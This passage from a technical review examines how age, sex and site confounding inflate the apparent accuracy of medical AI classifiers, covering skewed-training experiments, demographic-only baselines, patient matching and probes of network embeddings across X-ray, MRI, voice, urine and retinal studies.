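where σ runs over every way of pairing the points. Two identical groups have a distance of zero, and shifting one of them by three units raises it to three.

They chose one typical network trained on balanced data and one trained with an infinite ratio. From the test pool, they drew seven people for each combination of sex and diagnosis, measured the distances, and repeated this 1,000 times. The medians were as follows.

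| Training set | Distance between men and women | Distance between ill and healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| All ill patients male | 6.2 | 3.8 |

In the balanced network's embedding, diagnosis separated people about twice as much as sex did, whereas in the skewed network's, sex separated them 1.6 times as much as diagnosis did. Ill and healthy people were still almost as far apart in the skewed network as in the balanced one. An unequal sex mix cannot explain that distance, because half of each group were women.

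This supports the view that networks often learn the signs of disease but give more weight to age or sex. The result is a little surprising, because the skewed training set contained no exceptions, and the proofs suggest that a network may then never learn the real sign. One possible reason is that Knopp and colleagues started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, whereas the proofs assume random starting values.

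The result comes from one network of each kind. The 1,000 draws reused the same 40 people, so the narrow spread of the distances (the middle half of the estimates behind the 6.2 figure ran from 5.7 to 6.7) does not measure how much another network would differ. Each embedding also has its own scale, so ratios within a network are safer to compare than distances across networks, such as the rise from 2.1 to 6.2. Small samples inflate all the distances, because even two random halves of the same group would be some distance apart.

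The researchers also froze the embedding of the balanced disease network and trained a new final layer on it to recognise sex. This layer reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for a network trained to recognise sex from the start. The balanced network's embedding still contained a good deal of information about sex, even though its diagnostic performance stayed stable when the sex ratio of the test set changed.

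### Brain regions used for sex and for Alzheimer's disease

If a network trained on skewed data diagnoses partly by sex, it should rely on the parts of the image that reveal sex. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, checked this in brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with normal cognition. They trained ResNet50 and SwinTransformer networks on sets in which most of the Alzheimer's patients were one sex and most of the healthy people were the other. Their test sets reversed this skew, so relying on sex would reduce accuracy more than it would on a balanced set. Performance dropped markedly, and more for recognising Alzheimer's disease than for recognising healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones.

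The researchers then used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output, to rank the regions of a brain atlas by importance. They did this for the skewed network, a baseline network trained without the imposed shift, and a network trained to recognise sex. They subtracted the baseline ranks from those of the other two networks and correlated the differences. A high correlation means the regions that gained importance under the skew were also those that mattered most for recognising sex. In two skewed datasets, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for ResNet50, and 0.66 and 0.67 for SwinTransformer.

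These numbers overstate the overlap, because subtracting the same baseline from both rankings creates a correlation even when the networks have nothing in common. For three unrelated rankings A, B and C with equal spread, A − C and B − C have a correlation of 0.5. Achara and colleagues ran a test that accounts for this, and the overlap remained significant in only one of the two sex-skewed datasets, where it held for both types of network.

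The same group improved the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). They removed from each ranking whatever the baseline ranking could predict, rather than subtracting the baseline, and correlated what was left. For sex and Alzheimer's disease in a ResNet50 network, the correlation was 0.89, which is better evidence that the skewed network had shifted towards regions that reveal sex. It still shows only that the two networks respond to the same regions, and a region can contain signs of both sex and disease.

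### Finer doses in larger datasets

In the same work, Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 chest X-rays. They varied the share of training images that were exceptions to the link between sex and diagnosis from 0.5% to 50%, at which point the link disappears. With 0.5% exceptions, a ResNet50 network classified about 66% of balanced test images correctly, but only 26% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. As the share of exceptions rose, accuracy in the worst group improved, and the overlap between the regions used for diagnosis and those used for sex shrank towards zero.

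Balancing the training data made the diagnoses depend less on sex but did not remove information about sex from the embedding. A simple classifier trained to read sex from the ResNet50 embedding had an AUC of 0.92 with 0.5% exceptions and 0.91 with balanced data. With InceptionV3, the AUC fell further, from 0.88 to 0.76, but remained well above chance.

This is consistent with the calf images, in which sex became much more prominent under the skew. The classifier can use any direction in the embedding that separates the sexes, however small the differences along it, whereas principal components are the directions along which embeddings vary most. Sex can therefore grow from a minor part of the embedding to the main one while a classifier predicts it equally well throughout.

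Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also studied pleural effusion and sex, with 95% of their training images showing either ill men or healthy women. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.79 on balanced data and 0.46, no better than guessing, on data with the skew reversed, where most images showed ill women or healthy men. Their networks used two numbers in the embedding for the diagnosis. From these, a classifier that compared each patient with the 30 most similar ones identified sex correctly 85% of the time and the diagnosis 68% of the time. As in the calf images, sex dominated and some of the disease signal remained, but this dataset had thousands of patients.

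The amount of skew needed for a shortcut to matter seems to depend on the cue. Müller and Berens compared various corrective methods with ordinary training at increasing levels of skew. For sex in chest X-rays, several methods already helped when 70% to 85% of the men in the training data were ill. For an artificial image filter added to retinal scans, clear gains appeared only at about 90%.

### Skin lesions and group sizes

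Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied the sizes of the sex and age groups but not the prevalence of malignancy. They started from 35,884 images in a public archive, of which 7,074 showed malignant lesions. To get exact proportions from these uneven data, they used linear programming to maximize the number of malignant lesions under a set of linear conditions. These included equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a chosen ratio of men to women, and equal numbers of patients above and below 60 in each sex. For example, the set with 75% men had 2,206 malignant lesions from men and 735 from women, with the same numbers of benign ones. They then scaled all the sets to the same size.

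They built seven such sets, ranging from only men to only women, and trained networks on five versions of each. Half of the images for each sex showed malignant lesions, so sex did not predict the diagnosis. This makes the experiment more like Larrazabal and colleagues' than Knopp and colleagues'.

Skewing the training set toward men produced a larger gap between the sexes than skewing it toward women. Ordinary networks did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training set. They did equally well on both sexes with an even split or with 75% or 95% women, and did better on women only when the training set contained no men, by a smaller margin. Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had so few repetitions. On a separate set of lesion images from Italy, performance on the two sexes differed much less whatever the training mix, so some of the pattern may be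 specific to the archive.

The results for age were different. The researchers built one training set weighted towards younger patients, one with equal numbers in five age groups, and one weighted towards older patients. Patients aged 50 or under made up 35%, 20% and 5% of these sets, respectively. On a test set with equal numbers in each age group, the AUC was highest for this youngest group and tended to fall with age, whichever training set they used. The balanced set improved results for patients aged 71 to 80 compared with the set weighted towards younger patients, but it did not close the gap.

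Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and changes in pigment hide the signs of cancer in older skin. Some of the high AUC for younger patients may also come from an age shortcut, though the experiment cannot show how much. In the youngest group, the malignant lesions came mostly from patients close to 50, while the benign ones came from patients of all ages up to 50. Age therefore still predicted the diagnosis within that group, a weakness of coarse age groups. The networks could also estimate age there: in a version trained to predict age as well as the diagnosis, predicted age had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.71 with true age in the youngest group, and of about 0.1 or less in the others.

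Two variants of the training method did little to change these patterns. A multi-task network learned to predict sex or age alongside the diagnosis, and an adversarial network learned to make sex or age hard to predict from its embedding. Neither clearly improved the overall AUC. Both still did better on men when most of the training patients were men, and both still did worse on older patients.

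The multi-task network did equally well on men and women when trained on an even split or on mostly women, but so did the ordinary network. It had a clear advantage only when trained on women alone, and there the adversarial network also closed the gap between the sexes. The method probably doesn't explain that improvement, because the part of the network that predicts sex can't learn to tell men from women using patients of a single sex. When 95% of the training patients were men, the multi-task network labelled nearly every patient male, and Raumanns and colleagues think it had too few women to learn from. The adversarial network closed the gap when 95% were women, but did better on men when 75% were women.

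### Doses in experiments and in real data

The researchers choose the skew in these experiments, so the results cannot show how skewed real datasets are. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by citing a widely used set of COVID-19 X-rays whose positive images almost all came from a single source. That example concerns hospitals, so it does not show that sex is ever tied so closely to a diagnosis.

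The strength of these skews can be compared using the difference in log odds of disease between two groups. In the design of Knopp and colleagues, this difference is 1.4 for a prevalence ratio of two and 3.2 for a ratio of five. It is 5.9 for the 95% skew and 10.6 for the set with 0.5% exceptions. In the British records of treated glaucoma, it is 3.5 between adults under 60 and people over 80, so real risk alone produces a slightly stronger skew than a prevalence ratio of five, even before recruitment adds to it. The small difference in glaucoma between the sexes produces a far weaker skew than any of the skewed sets above.

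Evidence on how the degree of skew affects classifiers is most limited for age, the variable for which strong skews are most plausible. Every experiment that increased the skew in steps used sex. Jabbour and colleagues tested only a complete link between age and diagnosis, and Raumanns and colleagues varied the number of patients of each age without deliberately making the disease more common at some ages than others.

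## Re-analyses of clinical datasets with age and sex held equal

In most clinical datasets, the link between age and diagnosis depends on how participants were recruited, and researchers can examine its effect only afterwards. They can measure how well age and sex alone predict the diagnosis, test the classifier on people of similar age, or pair each ill person with a healthy one of the same age and sex. Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, applied all three checks to a network that detects Parkinson disease from the voice.

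The recordings came from the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset, a public collection from 833 people at five clinical sites in the United States and Canada. Parkinson disease impairs the movements that produce speech, but ageing also lowers the pitch of the voice and makes it less regular. The 106 people with the disease were 72 years old on average, and the 147 healthy controls were 45. The study grew out of a summer school where newcomers to voice research noticed this age gap within hours.

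### Baselines from age and sex alone

A demographic-only baseline is a simple classifier that receives only each person's age and sex. Shukla and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the same formula as a network's single final layer, with age and sex in place of the embedding. They divided the participants into five parts, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until everyone had a score from a model that had not trained on them. The baseline and the network used the same splits, so neither could do better just because it had an easier set of people to rank.

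If ages are normally distributed in both groups, the AUC from age alone depends on a single quantity, the standardised mean difference d. This is the gap between the mean ages divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of age among the ill, and m₀ and s₀ are the same for the healthy. Ranking people by age gives an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. In the Parkinson cohort d is 1.84, so the predicted AUC is 0.90.

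Age alone gave an AUC of 0.875, and adding sex did not improve it. The voice network, which has 86.4 million parameters, did not outperform age alone. Its AUC was 0.843, and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.36).

The network seems to have learned more than age. When Shukla and colleagues averaged its predictions with those of the baseline, the AUC rose to 0.924, so the recordings contained useful information that age did not. That information may have been related to the participants' countries, discussed below, rather than to Parkinson disease.

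Shukla and colleagues also surveyed 13 published studies of Parkinson disease and the voice. Only seven reported the ages of both ill and healthy participants. None reported a baseline using only demographics or a test within a restricted age range. Shukla and colleagues selected the 13 studies without a systematic search, so the sample gives only a rough idea of practice in the field.

### Testing within a narrow age band

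Restricting participants to a narrow age range removes most of what age can contribute. Among those aged 55 to 85, the AUC from age alone fell to 0.655, while the network's was still 0.805. Among those aged 60 to 80, whose mean ages differed by only 1.4 years, the AUC was 0.568 for age alone and 0.787 for the network, which was now clearly better (P = 0.001).

That network had trained on people of all ages, so Shukla and colleagues trained a new one on only the 129 people aged 60 to 80. It reached an AUC of 0.798. The similar result suggests that the original network's performance in that age range did not depend on what it had learned from the wider age gap. But 129 people are very few for a network of this size, and the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the five parts of the data. The researchers also decided when to stop training by checking performance on the same people they then scored,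 which tends to inflate all the network's AUCs.

### Matching ill and healthy people

Restricting a dataset to an age band can leave some imbalance within the band. For ages 60 to 80, d was still 0.23, and researchers conventionally aim for less than 0.1. Matching balances the groups more closely by selecting healthy people to fit the ill ones.

Exact matching sorts people into groups that share every chosen characteristic, such as women in their sixties, and keeps equal numbers of ill and healthy people in each. In the example glaucoma cohort of 1,000 people, exact matching on age group would keep 100 ill and 100 healthy people in each age group and discard the other 600. Each extra characteristic multiplies the number of groups, so more groups contain only ill or only healthy people and have to be dropped.

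Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each ill person in turn with the most similar healthy person still available. A caliper sets the largest difference allowed within a pair, for example three years of age, and ill people with no match within that limit are excluded. A tighter caliper gives closer pairs but fewer of them.

To match people on several characteristics at once, researchers often pair them on a propensity score. In treatment studies, this is the estimated probability of receiving the treatment. Here it is the estimated probability of being in the ill group, given age and sex. It usually comes from a logistic regression, so it is the same as the prediction of a demographic-only baseline. If the people in each pair have nearly equal scores, that baseline can barely separate the two groups, and its AUC falls to about 0.50.

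Two people with equal propensity scores can still differ in age and sex. If the disease is more common in men, for example, a man may have the same score as a slightly older woman. Researchers therefore check the standardised mean difference (d) for each characteristic separately. A d of 0.1 for age corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53 for a classifier that uses only age.

Significance tests are less suitable for this check because their results also depend on sample size. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, matched 636 people with Alzheimer's disease to 636 healthy people on age and sex, separately for each model of brain scanner. The mean ages still differed by 0.9 years, which was statistically significant (P = 0.031) although d was only 0.12. The same difference would have been far from significant with only 28 pairs.

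### Matching the test patients or the training patients

Researchers can match only the test set, or the training set as well. Matching only the test set shows how well an existing classifier performs when age can't improve its accuracy. This can underestimate how much information about the disease the images contain, because the classifier still uses age, as the ideal classifier for the example cohort did on balanced data.

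When patients are matched by age before training, age no longer helps a classifier predict the outcome, but there are fewer examples to train on. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues matched their participants before training, as did Maldonado-Garcia, Bonazzola and colleagues (2025) in *Predicting cardiovascular disease risk using retinal optical coherence tomography imaging*. The 2025 study compared 612 people who later had a heart attack or stroke with 2,234 who did not, and the mean age was 60.78 in both groups. Its classifier used retinal scans and clinical data and reached an AUC of 0.75, which is very unlikely to be due to age or sex.

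### A country with no healthy participants

Country was a confounder in the voice recordings, as was age. All 62 Canadians in the Parkinson cohort had the disease, and every healthy control was from the United States. The dataset did not identify the clinical sites, so Shukla and colleagues used country as a rough substitute.

A rule that labelled every Canadian ill and everyone else healthy would have an AUC of 0.79 in the full cohort. Among people aged 60 to 80, its AUC would still be 0.77, close to the network's 0.787. The network could therefore have relied on differences in microphones, rooms or accents between Canadians and the others. Retraining within the age band does not rule this out, because 45 of the 84 ill people in the band were Canadian.

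Shukla and colleagues then tested the original network on only the Americans aged 60 to 80, and its AUC fell to 0.726. They regard this as their least confounded estimate. It is based on 39 ill and 45 healthy people, and a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.84.

They matched 28 pairs from the same group on a propensity score for age and sex, with a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations. This reduced d to 0.095 for age and 0.071 for sex. They matched only the test participants and did not retrain the network.

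| Participants tested | Number | AUC from age alone | AUC of the voice network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 252 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Aged 55 to 85 | 151 | 0.655 | 0.805 |
| Aged 60 to 80 | 129 | 0.568 | 0.787 |
| Aged 60 to 80, network retrained | 129 | 0.555 | 0.798 |
| Aged 60 to 80, United States only | 84 | – | 0.726 |
| Aged 60 to 80, United States only, matched | 56 | 0.504 | 0.760 |

In the matched pairs, the AUC was 0.760, significantly better than that of age alone (P = 0.02). It was higher than the 0.726 in the group the pairs came from, probably because of which people happened to have a match.

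The network probably does detect some sign of Parkinson disease that is separate from age, though a much weaker one than the full-cohort AUC implies. Differences among the American sites could account for part of this remaining signal. The network was also sensitive to how the recordings were processed. When Shukla and colleagues applied it to an earlier release of the dataset, which contained the same people's recordings at a different frequency resolution, the AUC was only 0.618. Part of that fall may be due to the comparison group, which in this test included everyone without Parkinson disease rather than only the healthy controls.

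The results for dementia looked similar but are less informative about the disease. In the full cohort, age alone gave an AUC of 0.905 and the network gave 0.895. Between ages 60 and 80, age alone gave 0.598 and the network gave 0.809. But 48 of the 50 people with dementia in that age band were Canadian, so country alone would give an AUC of 0.98. The dementia analysis also used the same controls as the previous one, so its results are not independent confirmation.

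### A urine test whose accuracy survived matching

Matching on age barely changed the performance of a urine test for cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Urine Volatomic Assay for Multi‐Cancer Detection*, Campit, Balaji and colleagues (2026) measured volatile compounds in urine from 491 people with one of ten cancers and 200 healthy controls. The people with cancer averaged 59 years old and the controls 41. Age and sex alone gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.990 for the assay. Nearest-neighbour matching on age, with a three-year caliper, left 222 people. In this matched sample, age alone gave an AUC of 0.519, while the assay gave 0.994.

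Age therefore explains almost none of the assay's accuracy, but the origin of the samples might explain much more. One supplier provided all 200 control samples and 59 of the cancer samples, while two others provided only cancer samples. A rule that labelled everything from those two suppliers as cancer would have an AUC of 0.94, and matching on age does not prevent a classifier from using such a rule. The largest supplier of cancer samples used collection sites approved by ethics committees in Ukraine and Turkey, so diet and sample handling may have differed too. Campit and colleagues had no data on diet, smoking, medication or how long samples stood before freezing.

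The assay's errors fit this concern. At a threshold that correctly classified 98% of the controls, it detected 422 of the 432 cancers from the cancer-only suppliers, but only 29 of the 59 from the supplier that also provided the controls. Cancer type may partly explain this difference, since the suppliers provided different types and 29 of the 40 missed cancers were bladder cancers.

Among samples from the mixed supplier, the assay's AUC was 0.936. A separate analysis restricted to that supplier gave 0.983, compared with 0.892 for age and sex. These comparisons are more informative than the overall AUC of 0.990, and matching on age within that supplier would make them more informative still. The company developing the assay funded the study, and its chief executive and an employee are among the authors.

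### Children as controls for COVID-19

Matching requires ill and healthy people of overlapping ages. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers of X-ray classifiers used data without this overlap. Public collections of COVID-19 X-rays contained few healthy people, so developers took controls from older collections. They often used a set of X-rays of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou, China.

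Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, traced the spread of the children's X-rays into two public compilations, which had merged them with a COVID-19 collection in which the youngest patient was 20 and the average age was 54. The dataset described in *Uncertainty-driven ensembles of deep architectures for multiclass classification* (2020) is typical of such mixing. Its 576 COVID-19 images came from adults, while its images of healthy lungs and other types of pneumonia came from the children.

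*COVID-CXNet* (2020) warned early of "pediatric bias", because children's lungs differ anatomically from adults', and its developers collected healthy X-rays from other sources. But Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found that 16 of the 61 COVID-19 imaging papers they reviewed had used the children's X-rays as controls, often without mentioning their ages. They concluded that a model developed on such data is likely to appear more accurate than it is, because it merely tells children from adults.

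With these data, age alone separates the two groups with an AUC of 1.0. No narrow age band contains both groups, since the closest pair would be 15 years apart, so nobody can use the data to estimate how much a network has learned about COVID-19. Adult controls would solve only part of the problem if they came from a different collection. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes combining separate collections of ill and healthy patients as "near worst-case confounding". Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network identified which collection an X-ray came from, with an AUC of at least 0.92, after the lungs had been removed from the image.

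### Coughs and speech in the UK

For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) recorded coughs, exhalations and a spoken sentence from 67,842 people, enough for strict matching. Of these, 23,514 had tested positive for the virus. With a random split into training and test participants, a network reached an AUC of 0.846 from recordings of the sentence.

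They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people by exact matching. Each infected person had an uninfected counterpart with the same ten-year age band, gender, recruitment channel and answers to six items about symptoms and asthma. The AUC on this set was 0.619. Retraining on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people, matched in a similar way, made little difference. It raised the AUC to 0.635 on this test set, but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.604 on a second matched test set of people who had joined the study later.

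Age alone cannot account for the fall from 0.846. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, examined the 37,018 complete submissions received by November 2021. The median age of infected participants was 12 years below that of the others, but infection was also very strongly linked to recruitment channel and symptoms. Nearly all infected participants came from a testing service aimed mainly at people with symptoms or known contacts, and nearly all uninfected ones came from a random survey of the population. From the counts in the paper, recruitment channel alone would give an AUC of 0.97. Labelling everyone with symptoms as infected would give 0.87, slightly more than the network achieved from the recordings.

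Matching on symptoms also removes a real effect of the disease, since COVID-19 causes coughs. Matching on age avoids this problem because no disease changes a patient's age. Coppock and colleagues accepted the loss because they wanted to know what a recording adds to the symptoms people can report themselves. In a simulated general population in which 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the AUC was 0.733 using recordings, 0.757 using symptoms and demographic data, and 0.787 using both combined.

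Even the remaining 0.62 may not come from the infection. To check for unmeasured confounders, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's acoustic features with those of the most similar uninfected person. If a simpler audio classifier had relied only on changes caused by the virus, its AUC should have fallen to 0.50. It fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that something else, such as the recording environment or unreported symptoms, still separated the groups. The researchers do not consider this conclusive.

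### Small samples and discarded patients

Strict matching leaves few people to test. Shukla and colleagues restricted age and country and then formed pairs, which left only 56 of the 253 participants in the Parkinson cohort. The 95% confidence interval for the matched AUC runs from 0.63 to 0.88, so the voice could be a weak indicator of the disease or a fairly good one. Narrowing that interval to ±0.05 would take about 175 pairs. Larger studies can also lose many people, as when Tan, Nguyen and colleagues had to discard 917 of their 1,553 healthy participants.

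The people excluded by matching also tend to differ from those who remain. Matched results apply only to ages at which the dataset contains both ill and healthy people, so a test on people aged 60 to 80 cannot show how well a network recognises Parkinson disease at 45. If the oldest patients have the most advanced disease, excluding them removes the easiest cases, and the AUC falls even if the network never used age. Shukla and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.843 to 0.787 to age confounding, but some of it could have come from a harder mix of patients. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for matching during recruitment, so that fewer participants are discarded later.

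## Probing studies: what embeddings reveal about age and sex

Probing measures how well a simple classifier can recover age or sex from a model's embedding, whereas matching tests the model by changing which patients it has to rank. Knopp and colleagues trained a new final layer to recognise sex from the embedding of a disease network, and it succeeded even though the network's training data were balanced. Larger studies have found information about age and sex in most of the embeddings they examined. It is harder to find out where that information comes from and whether a diagnosis depends on it.

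### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher passes every image through a finished network, stores the embeddings and makes no further changes to the network. A linear probe has the same form as a classifier's final layer, but training fits its weights to the patients' recorded sex instead of their diagnoses. The researcher then measures the AUC on other patients. For age in years, the probe is a linear regression. Its usual measure is R², the share of the variation in age that it explains:

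R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is a patient's age, âᵢ is the probe's estimate of it, and ā is the average age. A perfect probe has an R² of 1. Predicting the average age for every patient gives an R² of 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative R².

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear probes on the embeddings of three foundation models, using chest X-rays of 15,000 patients from the public CheXpert dataset. They divided the patients into four age groups and averaged the AUCs for telling each group from the rest.

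| Foundation model | Trained on | AUC for sex | AUC for age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Scientific images with captions | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays, including CheXpert | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A probe's score also depends on the patients. Sharma probed the same layer of RETFound, a foundation model for retinal photographs, on two datasets. The R² for age was 0.65 on PAPILA and 0.18 on the larger ODIR-5K, possibly because R² tends to be higher when patients' ages vary more.

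A low probe score is weak evidence that an embedding lacks information about age or sex. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier cannot read the property at that layer. More flexible probes, such as small neural networks, sometimes find more. In a separate comparison by Askari and Golnari, the AUC for predicting age from BiomedCLIP embeddings rose from 0.75 with a linear probe to 0.82 with a small network. But a flexible enough probe can recover anything that is computable from the image, so its success may reflect the probe's abilities more than the embedding. A high score therefore needs a control.

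### A chest X-ray audit with untrained controls

An earlier study, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), supplied such controls. Glocker and colleagues were responding to researchers who had trained a new final layer to predict race from a disease network's embedding, and had taken its success as a sign that disease networks are likely to use race in their decisions. They repeated the test for race and sex on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two collections covering 86,000 patients in total. They also applied it to networks that could not have learned any link between sex and disease. The table gives the AUC for recognising sex among White patients, the largest group.

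| Network that produced the embedding | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Trained to detect disease, male patients only | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Trained to recognise sex | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a network with random weights preserved enough of the image for a probe to recognise sex fairly well. The disease networks started from a network trained on photographs, and training on disease raised its score by only 0.02 or 0.03. Most of the information about sex was therefore available before any of them had seen an X-ray. One network was trained only on men, so sex could not predict disease in its training data. A probe still recognised sex from its embedding almost as well as from that of the network trained on everyone.

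The control results depend on the type of network. In ResNet-34, a smaller network, random weights gave an AUC of only 0.68 on CheXpert, while weights trained on photographs still gave 0.91.

A probe could not settle whether the diagnoses used race or sex, so Glocker and colleagues combined it with three other checks. They first resampled the test patients so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. In the original CheXpert test set, the network labelled 23% of Black patients who had a finding as having none, compared with 20% of White patients. After resampling, both figures were 20%. Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, so differences in age and prevalence could account for the gap. For pleural effusion, however, the network still detected fewer cases in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%) after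 resampling.

Glocker and colleagues then trained a multi-task network to predict disease, sex and race from one shared embedding. Its AUCs for disease were within 0.01 of the ordinary network's, which they took as a sign that sex and race added little to the diagnosis. But the AUCs would also be similar if the ordinary network already made full use of sex. They replied that a probe should then recognise sex from the ordinary network's embedding about as well as the multi-task network did, but the probe's AUC was about 0.07 lower. This only partly answers the objection, because the ordinary network could still use a rough estimate of sex in its diagnosis.

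Finally, they inspected the principal components of the embeddings. In the ordinary disease network, the first component separated patients by disease. Men and women did not differ significantly along any of the first four components, or in their scores for pleural effusion and for having no finding. In the multi-task network, sex dominated the first component and disease the second. These components are at right angles, which suggested that sex and disease were largely unrelated, but the network's disease scores still differed significantly between men and women. Disease scores can therefore be related to sex even when sex and disease dominate different components.

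For age, by contrast, younger patients clustered with those who had no finding, in both the ordinary network's embedding and its scores. Younger patients are healthier, so an accurate classifier would show some of this pattern whether or not it used age as a shortcut.

### Heart ultrasound: predicting one attribute through another

A probe can also succeed because its target attribute is correlated with something else in the image. In the example glaucoma cohort, 80% of the older patients are ill and 80% of the younger ones are healthy, so a probe could identify the older patients with an AUC of 0.80 from an embedding that contained only the correct diagnosis.

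Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained whole networks to predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. Because they did not probe a frozen embedding, their results show what the videos contain. A network trained on about 100,000 Stanford videos recognised sex with an AUC of 0.93 on other Stanford patients and 0.85 on patients at a second hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. Its age estimates were off by an average of 7.4 years at Stanford and about nine at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

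The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the Cedars-Sinai videos and varied how closely race correlated with sex. When half of the White patients and half of the others were men, the AUC for race was only 0.57. As the skew approached its maximum, with all White patients male and all others female, the AUC approached 0.84, about as high as for recognising sex. Skewing by age, divided at 65, raised the AUC to about 0.85. The test patients presumably had the same skew, since recognising sex would not otherwise help to predict race.

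In the reverse experiment, Duffy and colleagues varied the racial mix while training networks to predict sex or age. The AUC changed little, staying between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age. These videos apparently contained too little information about race to help a network predict sex or age.

This is good evidence that the videos contain information about age and sex that does not come from race. Some of that information could still come from disease, because heart disease becomes more common with age and these experiments did not balance for heart disease.

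### Retinal photographs: clinical measurements that reduce to age and sex

The same problem can affect networks that seem to measure something clinical. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 12,000 retinal photographs of 3,000 people in Qatar. The networks predicted age with an R² of 0.89 and sex with an AUC of 0.97. Their R² was 0.54 for testosterone, 0.43 for relative fat mass, 0.40 for systolic blood pressure, 0.34 for the blood-sugar marker HbA1c and 0.24 for diastolic blood pressure.

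Gerrits and colleagues compared these results with a linear regression that used only age and sex, much like the demographic-only baselines in the Parkinson study. The networks did better than the regression for blood pressure and HbA1c but worse for testosterone and relative fat mass. The researchers then trained and tested networks on one sex at a time. For a fair comparison, they also trained networks on a random half of the data from both sexes. The table shows R² for each.

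| Predicted variable | Both sexes, half the data | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Testosterone | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The ability to predict testosterone almost disappeared within a single sex. A network that guessed each person's sex and gave the average level for that sex would produce this pattern. Predictions of relative fat mass also depended heavily on sex, especially in men, while predictions of age did not depend on sex.

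Blood pressure predictions did not depend on sex alone, but networks trained on one sex can still use age. When Gerrits and colleagues tested the original network within age bands, the R² for systolic pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger bands and 0.04 among people over 50. Some drop in R² is normal within an age band, because people of similar age usually differ less in blood pressure and R² measures errors relative to that variation. The researchers concluded that the retina holds some information about blood pressure beyond age and sex. Their results support this fairly well for people under 50 but hardly at all for older people.

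### Pathology slides from 25 organs

These early studies each used a single type of image and, for the retina, only a few thousand people. In November 2026, Chen, Verma and colleagues reported a far larger survey in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, covering 1.3 million microscope slides of stained tissue from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. A frozen foundation model turned each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers. A second network learned which tiles to weight most heavily and predicted the patient's sex, age group or race, which makes it a more flexible probe than a linear one.

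Averaged over organs, the AUC was 0.828 for sex and 0.733 for age, which the researchers divided into six groups. Results varied widely by organ, with an AUC for sex of 0.970 in stomach tissue and 0.594 in the pancreas, which had the fewest samples. Age was easiest to predict in the breast, at 0.882. The youngest and oldest groups were easier to recognise than those in between, with average AUCs of 0.82 for ages 20 to 34 and 0.80 for 75 and over, compared with 0.67 for 55 to 64.

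The age results may be slightly too high because Chen and colleagues split the data by sample, so someone with two biopsies could appear in both the training and the test data. For sex, they kept all of a patient's samples together.

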